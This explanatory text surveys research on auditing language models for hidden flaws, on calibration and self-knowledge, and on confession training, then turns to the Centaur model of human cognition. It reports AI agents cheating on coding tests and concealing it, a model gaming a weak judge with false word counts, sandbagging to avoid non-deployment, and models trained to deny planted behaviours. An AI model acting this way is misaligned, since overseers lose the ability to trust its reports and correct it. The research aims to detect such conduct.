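Researchers usually don't know what flaws a model has, so they can't tell how many an audit missed. They can test an audit method by planting a flaw and seeing whether auditors find it. Marks and colleagues did this in 2025 with the model that Anthropic had trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models. Three of four teams found the hidden goal. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, success depended heavily on access to the training data, and the team without it failed. Natural language autoencoders have since helped AI agents find this goal without the data, though only in a minority of attempts.

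*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. The researchers trained some models on conversations that showed the behaviour and others on documents that described it, then trained all of them not to admit to it. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour, succeeding if at least one was correct.

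The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write many text openings, without the usual chat format, for the audited model to continue. Tools that read the model's activations helped with some models but did worse overall than the best tools that didn't read them.

Success depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The agent's average success rate across tools was 51.3% on the easiest models, which were trained on documents, and 22.2% on the hardest, which were trained on conversations and more strongly trained not to confess. On the hardest models, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Having the model continue raw text worked best on models trained on documents, probably because it prompts them to reproduce what they read about themselves. A model with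 an accidental flaw has usually not been trained on documents describing that flaw.

Planted flaws may be easier to find for other reasons too. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's internal states, while a natural flaw may be more spread out. Their agent also knew there was a flaw to look for, and each flaw could be described briefly.

Planting a flaw can also make it harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) shows that training a flaw into a model often damages the model's general abilities. Across 19 models with planted quirks, the logit lens revealed the quirk better in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). Testing a tool on a badly damaged model could therefore underrate the tool. Since tests on planted flaws can either overrate or underrate a tool, researchers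 cannot simply adjust its success rate on planted flaws to estimate its rate on natural ones.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a way to find hidden behaviours without searching through prompts. The auditor briefly trains the model on a small, fixed set of examples, which can bring out a hidden behaviour even when the auditor does not know what triggers it. The evidence so far comes from controlled settings and does not include a comparison with other auditing methods.

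### When a search finds nothing

A clean result does support a limited claim. If a model passes n tests drawn at random from its normal inputs, the highest failure rate p that remains plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 1,000 tests without a failure, a model might still fail on up to 0.3% of its inputs, or 3,000 in every million. This limit applies only while new inputs resemble the tested ones. It doesn't apply to searches that generate their own questions, because those questions are not a random sample of what users ask.

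Testing every possible input is feasible only for very small problems. A form with ten fields and ten possible values in each has 10 billion combinations, and a prompt of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10⁵⁰⁰. For any practical set of tests, a model could pass them all and still fail on an input that nobody tried. One behaviour in AuditBench is to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treat everyone else normally. An auditor who never claimed to work at Anthropic could send such a model a million prompts without seeing the flaw.

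## Whether models can recognise and report their own errors

External testing can miss failures that nobody thinks to test for, but a model might flag some of them itself. A lending model could alert the bank that one decision is probably wrong, that it tends to misjudge self-employed applicants, or that it ignored an instruction to disregard postcodes. Each alert requires a different ability. A model may assign low confidence to one decision without identifying the kind of case it handles badly, and it may detect that it broke a rule without reporting it.

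### Calibration and telling right from wrong

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose it gives 100 answers with 90% confidence each, and 70 are right. The gap is 20 percentage points. When confidence varies, researchers sort the answers into bands of similar confidence and average the gaps, giving larger bands more weight. This is the expected calibration error (ECE):

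ECE = Σ over bands of (answers in band ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

A model can have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero even if its confidence scores don't separate its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that is right 70% of the time and gives every answer 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but a bank with time to check only 40 of its decisions could not use those scores to choose which ones. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures this separation. It is the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has higher confidence, with ties counted as half.

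The Brier score reflects both abilities. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Each model in this table gets 70 of 100 answers right:

| Stated confidence | ECE | AUC | Brier score | Errors found by checking the 40 least confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for every answer | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.25 | About 12 of 30 |
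| 70% for every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 | About 12 of 30 |
| 90% for 60 answers (54 right), 40% for the rest (16 right) | 0 | 0.79 | 0.15 | 24 of 30 |

The bank can fix poor calibration without changing the model. If its records show that decisions the model gave 90% confidence were right 70% of the time, staff can read "90%" as 70%, as long as new applications resemble the old ones. This correction doesn't show which decisions are wrong.

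### Confidence in a single answer

According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Kadavath and colleagues reported in 2022 that larger models were well calibrated when they evaluated their own answers, and that several models could be trained to predict whether they could answer a question correctly.

Results on harder questions were much worse. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) reports that when the company and the Center for AI Safety first published the exam, the models they tested had calibration errors above 80% and were right less than 10% of the time. By August 2025 calibration errors ranged from 34% to 89%. But the organisers had accepted only questions that several leading models failed, or on which the models did no better than chance. This selection favours questions that models get wrong with confidence, so the errors are probably larger than in ordinary use.

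ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 unpublished questions with four options each. Some were spatial puzzles or exact calculations. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for something almost nobody could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Someone who guesses at random and always states 25% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103. One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105.

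ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. This is weak evidence, because its score equals that of Claude Opus 4.6 to three decimal places. There is better evidence that accuracy and calibration can diverge in the models that were reasonably accurate but still scored worse than the random guesser. On the "unknowable" questions, the strongest models usually stated 25% but were right considerably more often. They seem to have used 25% to mean "I don't know", without estimating how good their guess was.

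A model can also express doubt by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test of factual knowledge whose current version came out in October 2026. It adds points for right answers, deducts them for wrong ones and does not penalise refusals. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% of questions right and a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model got about 12% of questions wrong and declined or only partly answered about 9%. This would mean that when it did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer more than half the time.

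Two versions of Gemini 4 gave a wrong answer in 4% of such cases. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest rate, at 8%. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, so a low rate may only mean that a model often declines to answer.

Some models' activations contain better information about their errors than their stated confidence does. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a direction in the activations that gave well-calibrated estimates of accuracy. Stated confidence lay in an almost unrelated direction (cosine similarity below 0.04). Steering the model to state a confidence that matched the internal estimate considerably reduced its calibration error. Part of models' overconfidence therefore seems to arise from how they put their confidence into words.

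### Predicting which tasks will fail

A user may want to know whether a model is likely to succeed before giving it a long task. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can estimate this, using 100 difficult programming tasks. An agent wrote a change to the code, and a second agent based on the same model reviewed it and estimated the probability that it worked. In another condition, the researchers told the reviewer to look for bugs first.

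| Model | Changes that worked | Average estimate | AUC | AUC when told to look for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Looking for bugs reduced the calibration error of GPT-5.2 Codex from 0.42 to 0.30. But its estimates of the chance of success fell by 11 percentage points for changes that worked and 12 points for changes that failed, so it became less confident without getting better at recognising failures. The other two models lowered their estimates more for failures than for successes, though with only 100 tasks these differences could be due to chance. In one case, a reviewer gave a short, plausible fix that later failed an 85% chance of working. The reviewer looking for bugs gave it 25%, having noticed that a later step would still leave out the new field.

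Models tended to distinguish successes from failures slightly better before seeing a solution, with AUCs of 0.53 to 0.64, but the differences were not statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is.

Overconfidence can lead a model to accept work it can't do. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine programming contracts in sequence. Success paid $1, failure cost $1, and each model had a 50% chance of being able to do each task. All the models remained overconfident, even though they could see the results of their earlier contracts. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned to turn down more contracts and earned more. They did this mostly by refusing contracts they already rated as less promising, and became only slightly better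 at recognising which tasks they could do. Other models, such as GPT-4.1, hardly changed.

A more recent study found that a much stronger model was also overconfident, though its forecasts still ranked problems usefully. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. They excluded 13 that were already solved or badly stated. The model's average forecast for the other 87 was 61.7%, but it settled only nine (10.3%). Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by forecasting 50% every time.

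But the forecasts ranked the conjectures better than chance, with an AUC of 0.714. The model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it gave at least a 75% chance of success, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician with limited time could therefore use the forecasts to decide where to start. The AUC is imprecise because it rests on nine successes, several of which used the same argument. The model also used its own forecasts to choose the problems, which favours problems it overrates, so it might be less overconfident about problems that other people choose.

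*Strangers to Themselves* tests more directly than per-task probabilities can whether models know what kinds of task they fail at, using 12 models and nine sets of behavioural tests. For example, the researchers measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user disagreed, separately for each exam subject, and asked the model to predict these rates. Llama 3.3 70B predicted a rate of 0% for every subject.

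Across all the tests, the models' predictions from a description of the situation had a correlation of only 0.04 with their behaviour. Showing them the exact questions raised it to 0.24. When the same models were asked what "capable AI agents in general" would do, their answers had a correlation of 0.28 with their own behaviour. Asking a model about itself mainly made the answers more flattering. On tests of harmful behaviour, models given only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Leading models were not detectably better than smaller ones at predicting their own behaviour. A bank that wants to know where its model is weak may therefore learn as much by asking about AI models in general as by asking the model about itself, and more by measuring the model's behaviour.

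### Describing a trained behaviour

Models do better at describing behaviours that researchers have deliberately trained into them. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models (trained them further) on narrow sets of examples. Some models learned to prefer a 50% chance of a large reward to a smaller guaranteed one. Others learned to write insecure code, or to manipulate a user into saying a secret word. The examples showed these behaviours without describing them, but the models could often describe them afterwards, for instance by stating "The code I write is insecure".

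In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) reproduced all three results with open models. They asked questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" and measured how often the responses matched the training. The rate was 100% for risky choices, 82% to 85% for insecure code and 56% to 72% for the secret word, depending on the word and on how much of the network the training could change. Some questions had only two possible answers, which makes the higher figures less impressive.

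The researchers then got almost the same self-descriptions without fine-tuning, by adding a single vector to the original model's activations. The vector for risky choices had little effect on descriptions of code, and vice versa, with only 10% to 22% of responses matching. So the models did not seem to acquire a general ability to describe themselves.

These results could have a simple explanation, similar to Lindsey's thought experiment about the word "love". A vector that pushes a model towards risk could make it choose the gamble and also make it more likely to write "risk" when asked what it prefers, without the model having observed its own choices. This may not matter to an auditor, since the answer is useful either way. But this mechanism might explain why models can describe one strong, simple tendency and still do badly on the varied behaviour in *Strangers to Themselves*.

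A self-description is more useful if it changes when the behaviour does. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, which can make a model harmful in many unrelated ways. They then trained the same models on correct answers or secure code to reverse the effect. At each stage they scored the harmfulness of the models' responses from 0 to 1 and asked the models to rate themselves on the same scale.

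| Average for three models | Harmfulness | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|
| After wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| After correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| After insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| After secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Across 15 versions of the models, harmfulness and self-rating had a rank correlation of 0.79. In the second row, however, the two smaller models' self-ratings are misleading. They described themselves as mostly harmless, although their responses were still much more harmful than before any fine-tuning.

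The trivia results have another possible explanation. A model that has learned to answer questions wrongly may also answer wrongly when asked whether it is harmless. It would then rate itself as highly harmful because it had learned to give wrong answers, and the rating would be accurate only by coincidence. This explanation applies less directly to the models trained on insecure code, whose self-ratings changed less.

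Developers can also train a model to deny what it does, as the AuditBench researchers did with the behaviours they planted in their models. So whether a model describes itself accurately depends on what training rewarded it for saying.

### Training models to confess

Models often recognise that they are breaking an instruction but do not tell the user. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined 467 cases in which AI agents cheated on programming tasks by satisfying a test that conflicted with the specification. In 97% of cases, the agent recognised the conflict in its reasoning, and in 35% it considered whether a grader, reviewer or auditor would notice. But the agents disclosed the conflict at least partly in only 259 of their reports to the user (55%), and the rate varied widely between models. OpenAI has also disclosed cases of its models hiding mistakes and making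 up data, according to Constantin's *"Not solved"* (2026).

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train models to admit such things. After the model has finished its answer, a system message asks for a second output, the confession, which contains:

1. every explicit or implicit instruction that the answer should have followed
2. an assessment of whether the answer followed each one, with evidence
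3. any uncertainties or difficult judgements

A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty and completeness, and this score does not affect the reward for the main answer. A model that cheats on a coding test can therefore keep the reward for cheating and get more for admitting it. This avoids the problem with penalising admissions in written reasoning, where a model can get more reward by leaving them out. According to the ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, OpenAI used this process in 25% of the training, on different examples from those in the ordinary training.

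OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it in situations designed to provoke scheming, reward hacking, invented facts and broken instructions. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess 4.4% of the time. As OpenAI defines it, this rate appears to be a share of all responses, not just those that broke an instruction. If a model broke its instructions in 200 of 1,000 responses and failed to confess in 44 of them, the rate would be 4.4%, although the confessions would have missed 22% of the violations.

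OpenAI does not give an average rate for false confessions, in which a model admits to a violation it did not commit. It says only that confessions are very likely to be accurate and that errors usually come from honest confusion. A follow-up, *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), reports that even before the training, when nothing had gone wrong, the model usually said so or did not mention the behaviour in question.

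The model failed to confess mainly because it had not recognised its mistake or because the instructions were ambiguous. Confession training may make a model more likely to report errors it has recognised, but an overconfident model that judges its faulty code to be correct will not report an error. Researchers also cannot easily tell whether a missed confession was an honest mistake, because the model's written reasoning may leave out what it had recognised.

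### Why a model might confess to a judge it can fool

If a model can trick the judge of its main answer, it might also trick the judge of its confession. Barak and colleagues argue that honesty will usually still pay better. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a hack. Hacking earns more on average. If it then denies the hack, it may again fool the judge half the time. But if it shows exactly how it cheated, the judge can easily check this and may accept the confession 90% of the time. Confessing is the better choice whenever

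P(judge accepts an honest confession) > P(judge accepts a false denial)

OpenAI used a deliberately weak judge to test confessions, in which a model reports its own violations. The tasks set a number of words for each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write the required number after a sentence, such as "(12)", whatever the real count was, and the judge increasingly accepted these answers. The same judge scored the confessions, but they became more honest, and by the end of training the model admitted nearly all its violations.

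This is good evidence for violations that are easy to point out, but the argument is weaker for violations the judge would never find. If the judge accepts 95% of false denials and 90% of honest confessions, denial earns more reward. The judge does not know the right answer in advance, so a model may have the least incentive to confess its most subtle violations.

The follow-up used an improved version of the training. On most tests, the trained model was more likely to report clearly that it had broken an instruction, whereas before it had often reported being unsure. Results appeared to get worse on a test of sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), in which the model learns that it will not be deployed if it scores above 50%. In most of the missed confessions, the model reported submitting wrong answers but did not report that it had done so to stay below the limit.

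Barak and colleagues also compared confessions with chains of thought as evidence for a monitor. On OpenAI's existing tests, which mostly check whether something such as a hint influenced the answer, a monitor often did worse with the confession than with the chain of thought, though confessions helped in some cases. The researchers note that being influenced by a hint is not necessarily a violation, so a confession may not need to mention it. But confessions also work when the model writes no chain of thought. While confessing, the model can also use the activations behind its answer, but the researchers have not yet tested whether this makes it better at judging its own answers than at judging another model's.

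The ML Safety Newsletter warns that confessions could become less reliable if developers use them to train away bad behaviour, because a model that hides its misbehaviour would escape correction.

The questions people ask also limit what confessions reveal. A lending model might truthfully report that it followed every instruction but not mention its postcode penalty, if no instruction covers postcodes or if the model does not recognise that it applies the penalty.

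## What deep learning models reveal about human intelligence

When Claude added 36 and 59, it gave the answer a schoolchild would give but reached it by a different route. A model can therefore match what people do without showing how they do it. In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr separated three levels at which one can understand a system that processes information:

- the problem it solves, and why (the computational level)
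- the procedure it uses, including how it represents the information (the algorithmic level)
- the physical parts that carry out the procedure (the implementation level)

A child, a pocket calculator and Claude solve the same problem when they add. The child carries the one, the calculator works in binary, and Claude combines a rough estimate of the sum with something like a memorised table of last digits. Claude and the calculator also both run on transistors, so systems can match at one level, such as the problem or the hardware, without matching at another, such as the procedure.

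Correct answers alone can't show which procedure someone used, but mistakes and response times can help. A child who forgets to carry when adding 36 and 59 will answer 85 instead of 95, and children may take longer on sums that need carrying. A model that explains human addition should get the same sums wrong as people do, for the same reason.

A model's strategy can differ from the human one without being defective. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Rathkopf and Millière (2026) use "mechanistic chauvinism" for the mistake of dismissing a model's strategy as not genuinely competent because of that difference. Claude's method does add numbers, though it is a poor guide to how children add.

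### Centaur

Most theories in psychology cover one kind of task. Prospect theory, for example, describes how people choose between options but not how they learn or plan. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) set out to build one model that predicts behaviour in any experiment that researchers can describe in words.

Researchers built Centaur by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, on Psych-101, a collection of 10,681,650 choices that 60,092 people made in 160 experiments. They had written out each participant's session as text, including the instructions, what the person saw and every choice. Training adjusted only a set of added weights, equal in number to 0.15% of the original weights, and counted only errors in predicting people's responses.

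They scored predictions by the negative log-likelihood:

NLL = −(average of log p(the choice the person made))

Lower scores are better, and guessing between two options scores 0.69. For participants whose data was not used in training, Centaur averaged 0.44, the original Llama 0.58, and specialised cognitive models 0.56. So Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one comparison.

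The researchers also tried experiments that were not in the training data. One was a variant of the two-step task, in which a participant usually chooses between two spaceships, each of which usually flies to one planet but sometimes to the other, and then chooses an alien who may hand over treasure. The variant replaced the spaceships with magic carpets. Another offered three options where the closest training experiment had two, and a third used logic questions from the US law school admission test.

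| New experiment | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step task with magic carpets | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Choice among three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None tested |

The gap in the second row overstates Centaur's advantage, because the researchers fitted the specialised model to the two-option task and did not refit it for the three-option one. It therefore did little better than guessing, which scores 1.10. Psychologists would normally fit such a model to the task at hand.

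A model that predicts each next choice well can still drift into odd behaviour when it has to continue from its own choices. Binz and colleagues therefore had Centaur generate whole sessions. In a task about exploring two uncertain options, it scored an average of 54.12 points, close to people's 52.78. In the two-step task, some people choose a spaceship again if it led to treasure, while others also consider where each spaceship usually goes. Centaur's simulated participants included both types and mixtures of the two, as the real ones did.

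### From predictions to a readable rule

Centaur's predictions don't explain anyone's choices, but they can show where an existing explanation falls short. Binz and colleagues demonstrated this with an experiment in which people chose between two products. Four experts of differing reliability had rated each product positively or negatively. The researchers worked in four steps:

1. They asked a version of DeepSeek's R1 to describe the participants' strategy. One of its suggestions was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert.
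2. They turned this into a formula. It predicted the choices better than three older theories did, but much worse than Centaur.
3. They examined the ten choices on which Centaur most outperformed the formula. In all of them, the person had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings, but a more reliable expert had recommended it.
4. They replaced the strict order of the two rules with a weighted average.

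In the final model, a product's score is

score = σ × (r1 + 0.5r2 + 0.25r3 + 0.125r4) + (1 − σ) × (r1 + r2 + r3 + r4)

Each r is 1 for a positive rating and 0 otherwise, and r1 comes from the most reliable expert. The number σ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly a person favours the more reliable experts. Suppose only the most reliable expert likes product A, while the second and third like product B. A scores 1 whether σ is 0.5 or 0.9, but B's score falls from 1.375 to 0.875, so the higher-scoring product changes from B to A. People are more likely to choose the higher-scoring product when the gap is larger, though they don't always choose it.

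The researchers compared the models by the Akaike information criterion, which measures how well a model predicts, with a penalty for each adjustable parameter. R1's rule scored 181.7, Centaur 72.5 and the new formula 71.7, where lower is better. The one-line formula did as well as Centaur, a network with 70 billion weights, and the researchers had used Centaur's predictions to work out what to change.

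Binz and colleagues conclude that people combine two mental shortcuts instead of weighing up all the ratings. The formula cannot show this, because it simplifies to

score = r1 + (1 − 0.5σ)r2 + (1 − 0.75σ)r3 + (1 − 0.875σ)r4

This formula is a weighted sum of all four ratings. A person who weighs every rating, giving less weight to less reliable experts, could make the same choices as a person who mixes two shortcuts. The researchers rejected a weighted sum with fixed weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, so the data are evidence against those particular weights but not against the idea that people weigh every rating. In Marr's terms, the formula describes which choices people make, and at least two procedures would produce them.

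The evidence is also weak. The experiment had fewer than 100 participants, and the researchers used only those held out of Centaur's training, probably about ten people. They tested the new formula on the same people whose choices it was based on.

### How much Centaur relies on past choices

Centaur reads everything a participant has done so far in the session, so it could predict the next choice from habits alone. Someone who has pressed the left key nine times in ten will probably press it again, whatever the task is. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, attribute much of Centaur's advantage to such patterns. They found that Centaur could beat specialised models even without a description of the task, and that on other tasks it did worse than those models when the past choices were missing.

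Using a participant's past choices to predict the next one can be legitimate, since habits are part of human behaviour. But Centaur could also infer from someone's first few choices that they were unusually patient. The specialised models could not adjust to such a person, because Binz and colleagues fitted each one with a single set of parameters for everybody. Some of Centaur's advantage may therefore come from having more information about the individual rather than from a better account of how people decide.

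A check by Binz and colleagues supports the same conclusion. In two experiments, on risky gambles and on choices between money now and money later, they had Centaur predict each response without giving it the others. Centaur then only matched the specialised models.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, changed the instructions instead. They took the four tasks on which Centaur had done best and tested three kinds of altered text:

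- With the instructions removed, Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks.
- With the instructions replaced by an order always to answer "J", it again beat them on all four.
- With everything removed except the participant's past choices, it beat them on two of the four.

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. Their results partly support this, since a person who could not see the instructions would be lost, at least at first. But Centaur did worse in every altered condition than with the original text, so it was using the missing information. The order to answer "J" is also a strange test of a model trained to predict people. The text that followed showed a participant pressing other keys as well, so a good predictor should conclude that this participant was not obeying the order.

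Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a larger test. They fine-tuned fourteen smaller language models on Psych-101 and removed information from the prompts of 27 experiments. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived:

retained = (ln k − NLL with altered prompt) ÷ (ln k − NLL with original prompt)

Here k is the number of options. With two options, ln k is 0.69. If the NLL rises from 0.49 to 0.59, the model keeps half its advantage.

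| What the prompt contained | Advantage retained |
|---|---|
| Everything except the instructions | 84% |
| Past choices, with vague placeholders for what the person saw and the results | −12% |
| Past choices only | −26% |

The models thus needed few instructions, as Liu and Ding had found for Centaur, but depended heavily on what participants saw and were told after each choice. Past choices alone were enough to predict behavior in the two sequential tasks that Xie and Zhu had studied, but not on average across tasks. When Oh and Gobet shuffled the earlier trials, the predictions hardly changed in a task where people pick the odd one out of three objects and trial order carries no information. The predictions did change in a task where each offer depended on the previous answer.

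These results count against the idea that such models use only past choices. However, a model that had only lost useful information could still score zero by guessing evenly. Scores below zero mean the altered prompts led the models to make confident wrong predictions, perhaps because they had never seen text with placeholders such as "a shape". Deletion tests on photographs have the same problem. Oh and Gobet ran these tests on their own models, not on Centaur.

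Their other main finding is that Centaur's size was unnecessary for the experiments it was trained on. Their reproduction of Centaur scored 0.524, while a model with 0.6 billion weights, less than a hundredth as many, scored 0.513 when fine-tuning could adjust a larger set of added weights. Size mattered much more on 18 new experiments, where eight comparable models scored between 0.788 and 1.033 and the larger ones did better. On these new experiments, only three of the fourteen fine-tuned models beat the best model that had not been fine-tuned, although all fourteen had beaten it on the familiar ones. For small models at least, training on human choices seems to teach regularities of particular experiments more than anything general about people.

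Oh and Gobet suggest using their models to estimate how much of people's behaviour in a familiar experiment is predictable. Psychologists could then see how much of that behaviour their own theories leave unexplained. Oh and Gobet do not regard the models themselves as theories of the mind.

### Prediction without a mechanism

*Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) objects that Centaur proposes no mechanisms of thought. It contrasts Centaur with cognitive architectures such as ACT-R and Soar, programs that specify how memory, learning and decision-making work and apply the same mechanisms to many tasks. A theory of this kind rules out some results. For instance, no serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists of words better than short ones. But a network like Centaur, if trained on invented data with that pattern, would probably predict those data well.

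The objection explains why a good fit reveals so little. If Centaur had predicted people badly, the cause might have been the data, the training method or the network's design, none of which is a claim about the mind. Binz and colleagues showed that Centaur does not fit just any behaviour. In a set of economic games, it predicted human players correctly 64% of the time but artificial players only 35%, much as human participants had. But Centaur had already been trained on human data, so this result doesn't show that the same network could not have learned to predict the artificial players.

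A theory of human memory would have to explain why people forget, but *Centaur: A model without a theory* (Bowers, Puebla and colleagues, 2025), a critique of the model, reports that Centaur can recall far more digits than a person can. It also reports that Centaur can give reaction times too fast for a human.

Orr and colleagues add that people and Centaur did not do the same experiments. In one experiment, people saw colours on a screen and had to press a key quickly for one colour and do nothing for the other. Centaur read sentences such as "You see colour1 and press nothing". Nobody has given people the text version to see whether they behave the same way.

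Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, tried to put a number on the gap between behaviour and mechanism. Their plausibility score runs from 0 to 1:

plausibility = 0.5 × structure + 0.25 × generality + 0.25 × performance

On the two-step task, Centaur scored 0.96 for performance, 0.37 for generality and 0.17 for structure, for an overall score of 0.42. It scored low on structure partly because its weights do not change as it does the task and its memory has no human-like limit. The overall score depends as much on the scoring method as on Centaur. Half of the generality score depends on senses and movement, which a text model cannot have. The requirements for structure come from one standard theory of how people do the task, so the score is wrong if that theory is wrong.

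Da Pelo and colleagues also gave general-purpose language models information about the task's rewards, without training them on human choices. The best, Llama 4 Maverick, reached a negative log-likelihood of about 0.54, close to Centaur's 0.51. The researchers take this as evidence that a model can fit human choices this well without a human-like mechanism. But when they removed information about the reward on the current trial, Llama's score worsened to 0.669, near the 0.693 expected from guessing. Participants do not know that reward when they choose, so the original result is weak evidence of how easily a model can match Centaur using only the information participants had. The researchers also estimated the general-purpose models' probabilities by sampling answers repeatedly, whereas Centaur's come directly from the network.

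The Centaur paper claims less than some of its critics suggest. It describes turning the model into a theory of human cognition as the next step, and proposes studying the model's internal features to find hypotheses about people. It also already addresses the objection that any further training might have helped. Versions of Llama fine-tuned by others for following instructions or for reasoning predicted people no better than the original Llama did. This supports the value of Psych-101, which even Orr and colleagues praise, but it does not provide the missing mechanism.

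### Similar activity from different mechanisms

Comparing internal states might reveal the procedure if behaviour cannot. Binz and colleagues used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scans of 94 people doing the two-step task. These scans track changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. For each person and brain region, they fitted a formula that predicts the region's activity from a weighted sum of a model's activations. They fitted it on two parts of the scanning session and tested it on the third. Centaur's activations gave better predictions than Llama's at every layer.

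When people read simple sentences in the scanner, the advantage in correlation averaged only 0.007 (95% confidence interval 0.0002 to 0.013) and was not significant at any single layer.

Such a correlation can arise without any shared procedure. Suppose a loan officer and a lending model judge the same applications. One region of her brain is more active when a case is difficult, and some of the model's activations rise as an applicant's score nears the pass mark of 600. Both are therefore higher for borderline applicants, so the model's activations help predict her brain activity. But she may be weighing the applicant's explanation of a missed payment while the model applies its postcode penalty. The fitted formula makes a match easier to find because it can use whichever of the model's thousands of activations happen to predict her brain activity.

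The detailed results for Centaur fit this interpretation. Its predictions were most accurate in the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand, and participants pressed the buttons with their right hands. Binz and colleagues suggest that this accuracy may simply reflect how well Centaur predicts choices. Orr and colleagues argue more generally, in Marr's terms, that the correlation reflects what the task requires of anyone who does it and gives no further insight into the brain's procedure or hardware.

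*Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022) argues that image classifiers can predict people's errors and brain signals well while relying on quite different features from the ones people use. In ordinary photographs, an animal's shape and skin texture nearly always go together, so a network that uses texture will agree with a person who uses shape. But when a picture combines the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant, most people call it a cat, while many networks trained on photographs call it an elephant. The paper recommends testing models with experiments like this, which change one factor at a time, instead of ranking them by how well they predict large datasets.

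Researchers can also ask which properties produce the agreement. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2025), Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues identified the properties that best account for how people and an image network pick the odd one out of three pictures. The network relied much more on visual properties, while people relied more on what the objects were. A single similarity score would have hidden this difference.

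### A global workspace in people and in Claude

The J-space is the small part of Claude's activations that the Jacobian lens links to words the model is ready to write. Anthropic's work on it goes beyond correlation because it includes interventions. The work starts from global workspace theory, which holds that the human brain has many specialised systems, such as those for recognising faces or controlling posture, that work in parallel and without awareness. At any moment, a little of their information enters a shared workspace, where all the other systems can use it. The person can then talk about it, hold it in mind and reason with it.

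*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, by Dehaene and Naccache, compares Claude's J-space with the brain's global workspace in detail. Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the global workspace theory of the brain and discussed the experiments with Anthropic during the work, so they are well informed but not neutral. They find close parallels in function, several of which rest on experiments in which researchers changed the J-space and observed the effect.

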